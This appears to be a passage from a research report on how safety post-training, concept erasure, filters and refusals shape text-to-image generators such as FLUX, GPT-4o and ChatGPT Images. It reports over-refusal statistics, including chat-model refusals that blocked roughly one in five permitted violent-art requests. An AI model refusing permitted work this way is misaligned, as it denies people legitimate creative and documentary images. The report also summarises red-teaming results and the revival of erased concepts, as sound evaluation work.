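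The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, with an ordinary prompt and when the edited model took over denoising after 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Takes over after 5 steps | Takes over after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
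| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods seem to work with an ordinary prompt, but their results differ in the other columns. When the model took over at step 10, it finished the erased concept correctly 62.1% of the time after UCE, compared with 78.0% for the unmodified model. After gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, it did so 3.2% of the time. Deliberate attempts to elicit the erased concepts also succeeded much more often against UCE and ESD-x than against gradient ascent.

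The three methods that left the least suppressed content in the model also did the worst on unrelated concepts, scoring 52% to 60%, compared with 70% to 75% for the others. A developer who wants a generator that still draws well therefore has a reason to choose a method that leaves the model able to produce the suppressed content.

The images a model generates in place of the suppressed content are another clue. As Lu and colleagues strengthened gradient ascent or task vectors, the model tended to produce a consistent substitute, usually a nearby concept. ESD produced more varied images, closer to what the model generates with no prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent substitute is not a reliable sign, since redirection can also produce one.

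The methods don't always fit neatly into these categories, either. STEREO looked like removal when the edited model took over generating the image at step 5, but much less so at step 10. In a different test, the edited models filled in a missing part of a picture. Even after gradient ascent, the classifier recognised the concept 61.7% of the time, but it saw the whole picture, including the parts the edited model hadn't drawn, so that figure is weak evidence of what the model could still do.

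Together, the two studies show that a model may still be able to draw an erased concept even if the concept doesn't return after further fine-tuning. UCE was the method most resistant to accidental return in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments. But when Lu and colleagues had edited models finish pictures the original model had started, the erased concept appeared more often after UCE than after any other method they tested. Fine-tuning on other celebrities apparently didn't undo UCE's redirection, but the ability to draw the erased concept was largely intact. If a developer used something like UCE on wounds, the generator could keep drawing bloodless battlefields through many later updates and still be able to draw wounds. Lu and colleagues didn't test abstract concepts such as violence, so it is uncertain how well this finding applies to them.

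### The control that relearning needs

Researchers can also train a model on the erased concept itself and see how quickly it returns. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) did this with Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After 100 training steps, only 1.5% to 18.5% of pictures from models treated with ESD, SPM, UCE or ConceptPrune were still free of the style. The share fell from 99% to 0% with CeFlune and from 92% to 72.5% with AdvUnlearn, which resisted best. Although UCE resists unrelated fine-tuning, it gave little protection against training on the style itself.

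A generator that never saw Van Gogh's paintings might also learn his style quickly, so the models' fast relearning doesn't show that they had retained it. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model almost entirely on photographs. Its text encoder had learned only from text, so it couldn't supply any visual knowledge of art. When they checked 10,000 of the training pictures by hand, they found no paintings and 71 pictures with some other art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations.

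They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred its imitations to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The model had presumably learned enough about colour, shape and texture from the photographs to learn a style from a few paintings. A generator that can already depict skin, cloth and red paint might learn to depict wounds just as easily.

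Suriyakumar and colleagues' own mathematical explanation of resurgence has a similar implication. They analyse a much simpler generator that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a matrix $W$. The noisy picture is $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ is the noise, and training minimises the average of $\|Wx_t - \epsilon\|^2$. The gradient is

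$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = 2\big(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big)$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $x_t x_t^\top$. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions, and $P_C$ keeps only the part of a matrix that lies along them. If erasure was perfect, $P_C W = 0$, and what remains of the gradient in those directions is

$$P_C \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

This isn't zero, so further training starts to put weight back into the erased directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable in this simple model whenever the new training overlaps with the concept. But the calculation starts from weights that contain nothing of the concept, so it applies equally to a generator that never learned it. It therefore explains how further training could rebuild a concept, but isn't evidence that a real model had kept one.

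The speed of relearning is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a control model pretrained on the same data without the concept. Both models are then trained on the same new examples for the same number of steps. Neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues included such a control.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, did include one, for much smaller generators called variational autoencoders. They erased the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits and male faces from a model of celebrity portraits. For each, they also trained a control from scratch without the erased class. They then trained every model for 50 steps on 20 examples of that class and computed

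$$R = \frac{\text{increase in the erased class in the edited model}}{\text{increase in the erased class in the control}}$$

If the edited model retains nothing of the class, it should learn the class about as fast as the control does, so $R$ should be close to 1. A value well above 1 suggests that the model retained some information about the class.

For male faces, $R$ was between 1.33 and 1.53 for all four erasure methods, so some knowledge had probably survived. The control also learned to draw male faces from 20 examples, presumably helped by its existing ability to draw female faces. Without the control, all of the edited models' progress could have looked like recovered knowledge.

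The result was reversed for the digit 1, where the four methods that left the other digits intact had values of 0.26 to 0.29. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign that the models had really forgotten the digit, but forgetting alone would give a value near 1. Such low values suggest that erasure also made the models harder to teach than one that had never seen the digit. A strongly suppressed concept could therefore return slowly even if the model still contains some knowledge of it.

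The experiment is small. Each value comes from a single run and 128 generated pictures, and the larger of the two models has 8.7 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mandal and Gottwald also erased a class from a diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters, but they did not train a control from scratch because it would have cost too much.

Friedrich and colleagues pretrained models on different shares of unsafe pictures, and these models could provide the missing control for a text-to-image generator. Researchers could suppress violence in the model trained on the most unsafe data, then fine-tune both it and the model trained on no unsafe data with the same harmless pictures. If violent images increased much more in the suppressed model's output, that would be good evidence that the ability had survived suppression. Both models use the same text encoder,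 so its knowledge of violent words wouldn't explain the difference.

Another approach is to look for traces of the erasure itself. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) studies how to identify which concept someone has erased from a diffusion model. A reliable method would give more direct evidence of post-training than relearning speed does, because if a concept had only been missing from the training data, there would be no edit to find.

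It is less clear how much of this applies to generators restricted by reinforcement learning. In theory, ideal reward training with a divergence penalty never reduces the probability of an unsafe picture to zero, so the ability to produce one should survive. But Suriyakumar et al. and Lu et al. tested only erasure methods. Someone would have to repeat their experiments on a reward-trained generator to find out whether images of wounds return as readily.

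## Developers' tests of their own commercial models

Black Forest Labs has come closest to publishing a comparison of a commercial generator with and without its safety training. Cinder, an outside firm, tested how readily early, intermediate and final checkpoints of the FLUX.2 models could produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. In February 2026, Black Forest Labs reported that post-training had reduced "vulnerabilities" by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints.

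OpenAI has published many more figures, but they describe the ChatGPT service, which combines the image generator with a chat model and several filters. Most of the figures measure the chat model and filters.

### The FLUX checkpoint tests

Black Forest Labs was already testing checkpoints of its image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, in 2025. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) covers the model's safety training in one sentence, which mentions "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training" against non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. "Adversarial training" could mean training against hostile prompts, but the paper also uses the phrase for a technique that makes generation faster. A longer statement on the model's NVIDIA page reports that outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of the [pro] and [dev] versions. It reports that the final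 checkpoints showed "very high resilience" but gives no rates.

The FLUX.2 tests covered the 32-billion-parameter [dev] model and four smaller [klein] models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. According to Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2-dev*, outside testers adversarially tested the checkpoints produced by the data filtering and several rounds of targeted fine-tuning, and the company fine-tuned again in response to what they found. Outside testers ran a final test of about 2,800 prompts before the company released [dev]. The comparison published in February tested the whole family and its rivals on about 3,800 prompts, some of them accompanied by uploaded pictures.

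People labelled the results, which avoids a problem in the academic studies, where counts for the same unmodified model vary with the automatic detector used. The labellers also recorded how a model had avoided a violation, for instance by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. In the battlefield painting, a model might likewise show the soldiers unhurt, leave the injured outside the frame or cover an injury with a coat. Black Forest Labs used these observations to refine its fine-tuning but didn't publish how common each response was.

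### Why the checkpoints are better evidence than the rivals

If checkpoints from one model's development come from the same pretraining run, they share its pictures, captions and architecture, so $D$ stays fixed in the formula for the effect of safety training. Filters on the service probably don't explain the drop either, because Black Forest Labs describes moderation as a further safeguard that could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities.

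The reduction also came after data filtering. If the filter had eliminated all the unwanted content, later training would have had nothing to suppress. Friedrich and colleagues' experiments had already suggested that some would survive filtering. The FLUX.2 result is evidence that this also happens in a commercial generator, and that fine-tuning can then remove most of what remains.

Black Forest Labs gives more prominence to its finding that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This comparison may help someone choosing a model to download, but it is weak evidence about post-training because the rival models had different training data, captions and architectures. A developer that strictly filtered its training data could have a tenfold advantage over one that did no filtering, even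 before either did any safety fine-tuning. A model that follows prompts badly could also score well because it fails to draw what the tester requested.

The models also didn't all face the same test. Cinder tested models that could generate and edit pictures on both tasks, and the rest on only one. If editing attacks succeed more or less often than text prompts, that alone would shift the ranking. The checkpoint series largely avoids these problems because it compares the model with its own earlier versions.

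### What a 77–98% reduction leaves open

Black Forest Labs hasn't published the absolute violation rates behind the percentages. Its chart shows each model's rate relative to that of Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, which did worst in the test. The size of safety training's effect depends on the absolute rates. If an early checkpoint produced a violation for 40% of prompts, a 77–98% reduction would be 31 to 39 percentage points. If it started at 4%, the same reduction would be only 3 or 4 points, and data filtering might account for most of the model's safety.

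The company also commissioned the test and chose what to publish. There is no particular reason to doubt Cinder's counts, but Cinder's findings guided the fine-tuning, and Cinder then tested the fine-tuned models. If the final prompts resembled the earlier ones, the models may resist Cinder's prompts better than other people's. A second firm could check this with its own prompts.

Some checkpoints also differ by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. FLUX.2 [dev] uses guidance distillation, which trains a student network $v_\phi$ to produce in one pass what ordinary guidance computes from two predictions:

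$$v_\phi(t, x, y, w) \approx v_\theta(t, x, \emptyset) + w\,\big[v_\theta(t, x, y) - v_\theta(t, x, \emptyset)\big]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the original network and $w$ is the guidance strength. Step distillation instead trains a network to finish a picture in fewer steps. Both methods change the weights, though neither is intended for safety. A distilled network learns from the prompts its developer uses for distillation, so it could behave differently from the original on very different prompts, such as those in a safety test.

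Distillation can also reduce variety. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes a version trained without step or guidance distillation, whose output is more varied than that of the distilled models. If a generator produces a violation in one in ten attempts at a prompt, a less varied version might never produce it, or produce it nearly every time, without any safety training. Distillation could therefore have contributed to the reported reduction or partly offset it.

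The 4B Base model went through the safety process without those two kinds of distillation, so comparing it with the distilled 4B model on the same prompts would help show how much distillation matters. Outside researchers could do this with lawful content, because both models are available under a permissive licence. They couldn't measure the effect of the safety training itself, because Black Forest Labs hasn't released a checkpoint from before that training.

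The early and final checkpoints also differ in general post-training, which may raise the rate, as fine-tuning on attractive, safe pictures did in Friedrich and colleagues' models. If a similar increase occurred in FLUX.2, the safety fine-tuning had to offset it, and the 77–98% figure would understate the effect of the safety fine-tuning.

To identify NCII, labellers considered whether the person in the picture was undressed and whether they were still identifiable. A model could therefore reduce its NCII rate by drawing less nudity or by failing to preserve the person's face, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Developers would have little reason to choose the second, since people use editing models largely because they keep faces consistent.

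Black Forest Labs' published results also don't show whether the training made its models worse at permitted requests. OpenAI scored GPT-4o's image service on both violations and refusals of permitted requests. Black Forest Labs gives general quality ratings for its finished models, which compare well with rivals' ratings, but measuring the effect of the training would require a comparison with an earlier checkpoint. Lawful pictures of beaches, medicine or classical sculpture might have become worse. Cinder's tests also didn't cover gore, so they would have missed it if the training had removed the wounds from a battlefield painting as a side effect.

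Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that its tests didn't measure how well the safety training survives deliberate modification, including further fine-tuning or the addition of a small set of extra weights. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, but hasn't published evidence for this. That expectation needs a test because unwanted content returned readily in the open models Suriyakumar and colleagues studied, and because the company offers the 4B Base model specifically for fine-tuning. Without such a test, the FLUX.2 results also can't show whether training removed the model's ability to draw the unwanted content or only made the model avoid it.

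### GPT-4o: what the chat model's refusals add

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o image generation, published in March 2025, isolate a different layer, the chat model's refusals. OpenAI first ran the service with its prompt and output filters, then added the refusals. The "not_unsafe" score is higher when the system produces less content that violates policy, and the "not_overrefuse" score is higher when the system refuses fewer permitted requests.

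| Test set | Safe score, filters only | Safe score, refusals added | Not over-refusing, filters only | Not over-refusing, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

Red-teaming means trying to make a system break its rules. On the human red-team set, adding the chat model's refusals to the filters reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised over-refusal (the refusal of permitted requests) from 5.9% to 14.4%.

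Over-refusal increased most in the category closest to the battlefield painting. On 1,266 human-written examples of violent, abusive or hateful imagery, refusals raised the safe score from 0.914 to 0.952 but lowered the score for not over-refusing from 0.917 to 0.795, meaning that roughly one in five permitted requests was refused. The score for not over-refusing fell much less for erotic content, from 0.912 to 0.884. OpenAI says it is hard to separate harmful graphic violence from violence in creative, educational or documentary work, and these scores suggest that the chat model often misjudged the difference.

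Ordinary users would probably have noticed much less of this. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and safety improved by the same 0.3 percentage points. Red-team prompts are deliberately concentrated near the policy's boundary, where the chat model is most likely to make mistakes, so the 14.4% measured on them isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT refuses ordinary artists.

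The comparison is fairly good evidence about refusals, because the generator and filters were nominally the same in both runs. OpenAI attributes the refusals to the chat model's post-training, so the comparison indicates that post-training changes what the service returns. It doesn't show whether safety training changed the images the model draws, because both runs included filters and neither used a version of GPT-4o whose image generation had no safety training. If such training had already made the model draw bloodless battlefields, the safe score would be high in both runs, and the difference between them wouldn't show the effect.

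### Artists' styles and famous faces

Developers sometimes say that their generators can draw what the service restricts. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o can imitate the aesthetics of some artists when a prompt names them, and that it added a refusal that blocks requests for images in the style of a living artist. OpenAI doesn't claim to have trained the generator to forget those styles.

OpenAI added a blocklist of living artists' names to DALL·E 3 in 2023. Its own example shows how rewriting a prompt can remove a style without refusing the request. The same model weights produced one picture from "a Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors" and a different one when "Picasso-inspired" was removed.

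The tests of public figures are more informative because OpenAI attributed the outcomes to different layers. It found that an early version of DALL·E 3 could reliably draw public figures, and it responded with chat refusals, a longer blocklist, rewritten prompts and a classifier on the finished picture. It then tested 500 prompts from an early trial that were likely to produce a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% produced a picture without one, presumably in part because ChatGPT had removed names.

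On a separate set of 500 computer-written requests for public figures, the share of DALL·E 3's pictures that showed one fell from 2.5% in the early version to zero at launch. The generator could probably still draw public figures at launch, because all four added measures work outside its weights. The early version had also sometimes drawn a famous person whose name wasn't in the prompt, which is hard to explain unless the generator had learned that person's appearance.

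GPT-4o could also draw many public figures from a text prompt, but this time OpenAI allowed adult public figures at launch, with restrictions on particular uses and a way for them to opt out. DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o are different models, so the change can't be attributed to policy alone. It still shows why a developer might prefer to block something rather than try to erase it, since removing a refusal is much easier than teaching a generator thousands of faces again.

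### Steering DALL·E 3 away from sexual content

DALL·E 3 also produced mildly sexual pictures that nobody had requested. OpenAI describes the steering it applied when it reran a flagged prompt as a custom version of classifier guidance. The standard form of that method, turned around to avoid a category, changes the noise prediction like this:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) + s\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\text{flagged} \mid x_t)$$

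The last term points in the direction that would make the half-finished picture $x_t$ more likely to be flagged. Adding it to the noise makes the sampler remove more of what the classifier flags. The number $s$ sets the strength of the steering, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the clean picture in the noisy one at step $t$.

With this method, the rate of unrequested sexual or borderline pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. If OpenAI applied the same steering to wounds, the model could produce the bloodless battlefield on its second attempt without showing the user the first.

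### ChatGPT Images 2.0: fewer violations in thinking mode

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 comes closer to measuring what the generator produces. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that violated its policies, let the system generate the pictures, and worked out which ones each filter would have caught. It used a grading model to assess every picture ten times and took the consensus.

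| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the prompt check would catch | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations the image check would catch | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations either would catch | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both would miss | 27 | 58 |

The thinking mode test has more pictures because OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again after the first run produced too few violations to measure the filters accurately.

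In instant mode, 78% of the pictures didn't violate policy even before filters blocked any of them. Safety training may have made the generator avoid violations, but the generator may also never have learned some of the content, the chat model may have softened the request, or the prompt may have been too indirect to produce a violation in any model. The effect of safety training can't be isolated because there is no version of the generator without it for comparison. The restrictions before and during generation are incomplete, since 685 pictures that violated policy got through them.

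The thinking model's training better explains the gap between the two modes. OpenAI says it trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, using an approach it calls "Safe Completions". This approach trains a language model to give a safe and useful response where it might otherwise have refused. If someone asks for a photorealistic close-up of a mutilated soldier, the thinking model could instead prompt the generator for a grieving comrade beside a covered stretcher.

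That training can reduce violations without changing the generator at all. For any request, the chance of a violation is

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{request}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid \text{request})\; P_\theta(\text{violation} \mid y)$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the language model passes the description $y$ to the generator, and $P_\theta$ is the chance that the generator turns that description into a violation. Training the thinking model changes $\pi$. Suppose the generator violates policy 22% of the time when it gets the original request and 1% of the time when it gets a softened one. If the thinking model softens 73% of requests, the overall rate is $0.27 \times 22\% + 0.73 \times 1\% = 6.7\%$. A generator with exactly the same weights as in instant mode would therefore be enough to produce OpenAI's result.

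Another possibility is that the generator itself differs. OpenAI refers to a "thinking mode checkpoint", and if one network both reasons and draws, training it to transform requests might also change how it draws. OpenAI could help settle the question by giving the original requests directly to the generator used in thinking mode. If about 22% of the pictures violated policy, the rewriting of requests would explain the difference. If only 6.7% did, the generator must have become more restrictive or been a different model to begin with.

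The drop in violations from 22.0% to 6.7% barely changed what users would have seen. After the filters, 99.1% of outcomes were safe in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The thinking model produced fewer violations, but the filters missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. This is probably because the model had already transformed the obvious requests, so the remaining violations came from prompts and images that are harder for any safety system to recognise. The final safety rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe the generator is, since two systems can have nearly the same rate while one generates three times as many violating images before filtering.

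### ChatGPT Images 2.5: what "blocked" conceals

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI changed how it reports the results. It sorted each test prompt into one of three outcomes: the system generated a safe picture, the moderation system blocked the prompt and showed no picture, or an unsafe picture got through. These are some of the results for Sunburst, the more precise of the two models in the release:

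| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |

OpenAI defines the middle column, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", as prompts that moderation blocked without the user seeing an image. The name suggests that the generator drew something unsafe, but the column includes requests that a language model rejected before the generator began, as well as finished images that the output check discarded.

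Without any blocking, the generator might have produced violating images for between 0.64% and about 17% of the violence and gore prompts. The lower figure assumes that every blocked prompt would have led to a safe image, and the higher figure assumes that none would have. For sexual content, the range is 0.52% to nearly 90% because the prompt check rejected 89.1% of the requests. With that many rejected, a generator trained without nudity could get the same results as one that drew it perfectly.

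The earlier release suggests that many of the blocked prompts would have produced violations. In the September test, OpenAI blocked 23.1% of prompts for Images 2.0 and showed an unsafe picture for 1.64%, a total of 24.7%. In April, with every picture generated, a similar share of those from instant mode, 22.0%, violated policy. But the match could be a coincidence, because OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the filters in between, and it doesn't say which mode the September baseline used.

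Sunburst produced safe pictures slightly more often than Images 2.0 (77.0% against 75.2%), and moderation blocked it slightly less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Safer drawing, better rewriting of the prompts or a prompt check that rejected fewer harmless requests could explain them. None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown were statistically significant. For sexual content, the published shares of 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% match 1, 2 and 4 prompts out of 193, so an apparent fourfold improvement may reflect a difference of only three prompts.

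OpenAI also labels a higher blocking rate as better, and its tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5, unlike those of GPT-4o, don't report over-refusal. A stricter filter would therefore look like an improvement even if it rejected harmless requests, such as every battlefield painting. The results are for OpenAI's September system, and Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

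### Demographic defaults

A generator can also leave some groups of people out of its pictures even when no rule forbids drawing them. To counter DALL·E 3's skewed defaults, OpenAI had ChatGPT add details such as ethnicity and gender to vague prompts. OpenAI scored several versions of this system on a scale that is meaningful only for comparing them. ChatGPT scored 60.8 without tuned instructions and 64.0 with them. Adding a second rewriting step by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the instructions alone because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience.

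This changed the defaults without correcting the generator. It also led ChatGPT to sometimes add people to scenes that didn't need them. In one of OpenAI's examples, it put a Filipino man and a white woman among the citizens of a kingdom of potatoes.

OpenAI measured the variety of GPT-4o's pictures by generating 20 for each vague prompt. Among prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 46% produced more than one gender, compared with 35% for DALL·E 3. For the other 54%, GPT-4o drew the same gender all 20 times, usually male, and no filter or refusal caused this. The share of prompts that produced more than one race was 85%, up from 52% for DALL·E 3.

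The improvement over DALL·E 3 can't be attributed to post-training, because the two systems differ in nearly every way. However, OpenAI said it planned to reduce the remaining bias partly by including more diverse examples in the "post-training mixture". That would move the correction from ChatGPT's instructions into the model's weights. OpenAI could then measure the effect of the change by running the same 20-picture test on the model before and after it.

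## What developers' documents disclose about post-training

Developers describe their training more often than they publish measurements of its effects. These descriptions appear in model cards (short factsheets released with a model), technical reports and, increasingly, legally required summaries. They can show that a company used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL) on an image model, and sometimes why.

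### Google's model cards

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro Image lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" as one of six safety mitigations, alongside dataset filtering, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, safety policies and product-level filters. The critic is presumably another model that scores outputs. Google doesn't describe the reward or estimate how much any of the six contributes.

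Two later Google DeepMind cards, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026), repeat the list word for word. Google built the three generators on three different language models, so their training may well have differed, but readers can't tell from the list whether safety training was stronger in one than in another.

It's also unclear which behaviour the training changed. These models handle both text and pictures, so the RL on the list may have taught them to decline requests in words, to draw different pictures, or both. Google probably wrote the accompanying list of prohibited content for the whole Gemini family, since it includes medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, which is mainly a concern for text.

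Gore isn't on that list. Violence appears only under harassment, where one example is encouraging violence against people. None of the listed categories obviously rules out the battlefield painting, so if one of these generators left out the wounds, a user couldn't tell from the card whether Google had intended it.

The cards report quality much more precisely than safety. For Flash-Lite, Google DeepMind compares nine models on 13 tests of drawing and editing, and gives a margin of error for every score. It describes four kinds of safety evaluation but publishes no rate of unsafe pictures or mistaken refusals. Google also checks that each new model hasn't become noticeably worse at popular uses of earlier ones. That check could show that safety training had made portraits worse, but it might easily miss damage to rarely requested pictures, such as paintings of battlefield wounds.

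Google also used an automatic grader to assess the diversity of styles in non-photographic images from both 3.1 models, but neither model card includes the result. A fall in that score after RL would be a sign of mode collapse.

The cards contain little about the training data either. Google refers readers to the cards for the underlying language models for that information. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* notes that the card for Nano Banana 2 Lite gives the base architecture and known limits but no specifics about the training data.

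The newest Google image model in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index is Nano Banana 2.1, whose card is dated 6 October 2026. It runs on the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Finance.ua's *Google випустила нову модель генерації зображень Nano Banana 2.1*. The limitations that the article reports from the card, misplaced objects and blurry small text, are limits on what the model can do rather than restrictions on what it may produce.

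### RL for better-looking pictures

Technical reports on other generators tend to give more detail about post-training, and the purposes they describe are often visual. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's image generator, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Alibaba organised the fine-tuning pictures by subject and used human annotators to address particular weaknesses in the model. It required clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic pictures, to make the output more realistic and finely detailed.

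Training on pictures chosen this way could pull the generator towards bright, photorealistic images and away from, for example, an oil painting of a battlefield at dusk, particularly when the prompt doesn't specify the light or the medium. That would restrict the output, though not for safety reasons. Wounds could still appear in a battle scene, and greater realism could make them more graphic. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on attractive, safe pictures increased unsafe output.

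For the RL stage, Alibaba used DPO on a relatively large scale, because DPO can learn from stored pairs of pictures, and GRPO for smaller refinements. Readers can infer little from the choice of algorithm about what the training restricted, since either could train a model to favour bloodless pictures, depending on which pictures won the comparisons or what the reward model scored highly.

*Kandinsky 5.0*, a family of image and video generators from the Russian company Sber, is a clearer case because its developers state that the purpose of RL is to improve "visual quality and realism" (*Kandinsky 5.0*, 2025). They first trained a reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's model for interpreting pictures and text. Each training example contained a prompt, a better picture and a worse one. They chose the version saved after 1,300 training steps and used its scores to fine-tune the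 generator.

The developers used a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to supply the training examples instead of paying people to compare the pictures. This saves a great deal of labour, but the reward model may learn any difference between the winning and losing pictures, including ones the developers never considered. If the winning pictures happened to show less blood, the reward model could learn to penalize blood. The generator would then learn to avoid it, and the developers could still accurately describe the training as an effort to improve realism.

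ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists four stages of post-training: continued training, supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback, and prompt engineering. Prompt engineering usually means having a language model rewrite the user's prompt, which doesn't change the generator's weights. ByteDance therefore uses "post-training" more broadly than usual, and a restriction introduced in post-training could be a form of blocking.

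ByteDance also trained captioning models for the first two stages, so that the captions would accurately describe a picture's aesthetics, style and layout. This should make the generator respond better to requests about those things. It might not help much with requests for wounds if the captions describe a war painting's brushwork and composition but not its injuries.

A later report, *Seedream 4.0* (2025), cites Flow-GRPO and several other papers on RL and reward models for image generation. These citations are only weak evidence that ByteDance used the methods, and they don't show what it rewarded. The reports describe older models. By February 2026, Google was comparing its own generator with Seedream 5.0 Lite.

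The table adds OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, whose fine-tuning and tests are already familiar.

| Developer's document | Post-training described | Purpose or type of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini image cards | Supervised fine-tuning and RL | Safety, with feedback from people and a critic |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o image generation | "Aggressive post-training" | Visual fluency and, separately, refusals by the chat model |
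| Black Forest Labs, FLUX family | Targeted fine-tuning and RL | Fine-tuning against NCII and CSAM; no purpose given for RL |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO | Realism and detail in fine-tuning; preferences and reward-model scores in RL |
| *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* | Continued training, supervised fine-tuning, RL and prompt engineering | Human feedback in RL |
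| *Kandinsky 5.0* | RL with a trained reward model | Visual quality and realism |

The purposes that developers give for RL in the table depend partly on the kind of document. A model card has a section for risks, so Google lists RL there as a mitigation, but it probably also uses RL to make pictures look better. Engineers writing a technical report have more reason to explain how they improved the pictures. OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o's post-training differed in the same way. The table is therefore good evidence that RL is common in commercial image generation, but it doesn't reliably show which companies use it for safety.

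### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to complete a public summary of its training content, using a European Commission template, before putting the model on the EU market. Black Forest Labs filled in the template for FLUX 3, an image and video generator it released in the EU on 16 July 2026.

Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts the training data at more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. The company says the image collection includes "safety-filtered", "supervised fine-tuned" and synthetic datasets, as well as pictures that vendors made for particular purposes. It doesn't say how large the fine-tuning datasets or the other parts are.

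The Commission asks about some data used in post-training. Its section on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, particularly through distillation or "model alignment", and gives AI feedback in RL as an example. Another section covers human-labelled datasets that the provider commissioned and data that people generate through RL. In both sections, the Commission asks where the data came from, but not which outputs the developer rewarded or trained against, or how the model's behaviour changed.

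The template also has a section on removing illegal content from the training data, where providers describe their methods in general terms without revealing trade secrets. Black Forest Labs answers in one sentence about preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and refers readers to its development policy. The section covers only illegal content. Oil paintings of wounded soldiers are normally legal, so a developer could remove them all from the training data, or train the generator never to produce one, without having to mention it there.

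The boundaries between sections can make an answer hard to interpret. In its summary for FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs answered "No" in the section on other sources of data, which covers commissioned human labelling, although it had mentioned "human created labelling of images" earlier. It may have counted that work under private datasets from third parties, but its description of those datasets is too general to tell. A reader who saw only the "No" could wrongly conclude that people hadn't labelled any of the data.

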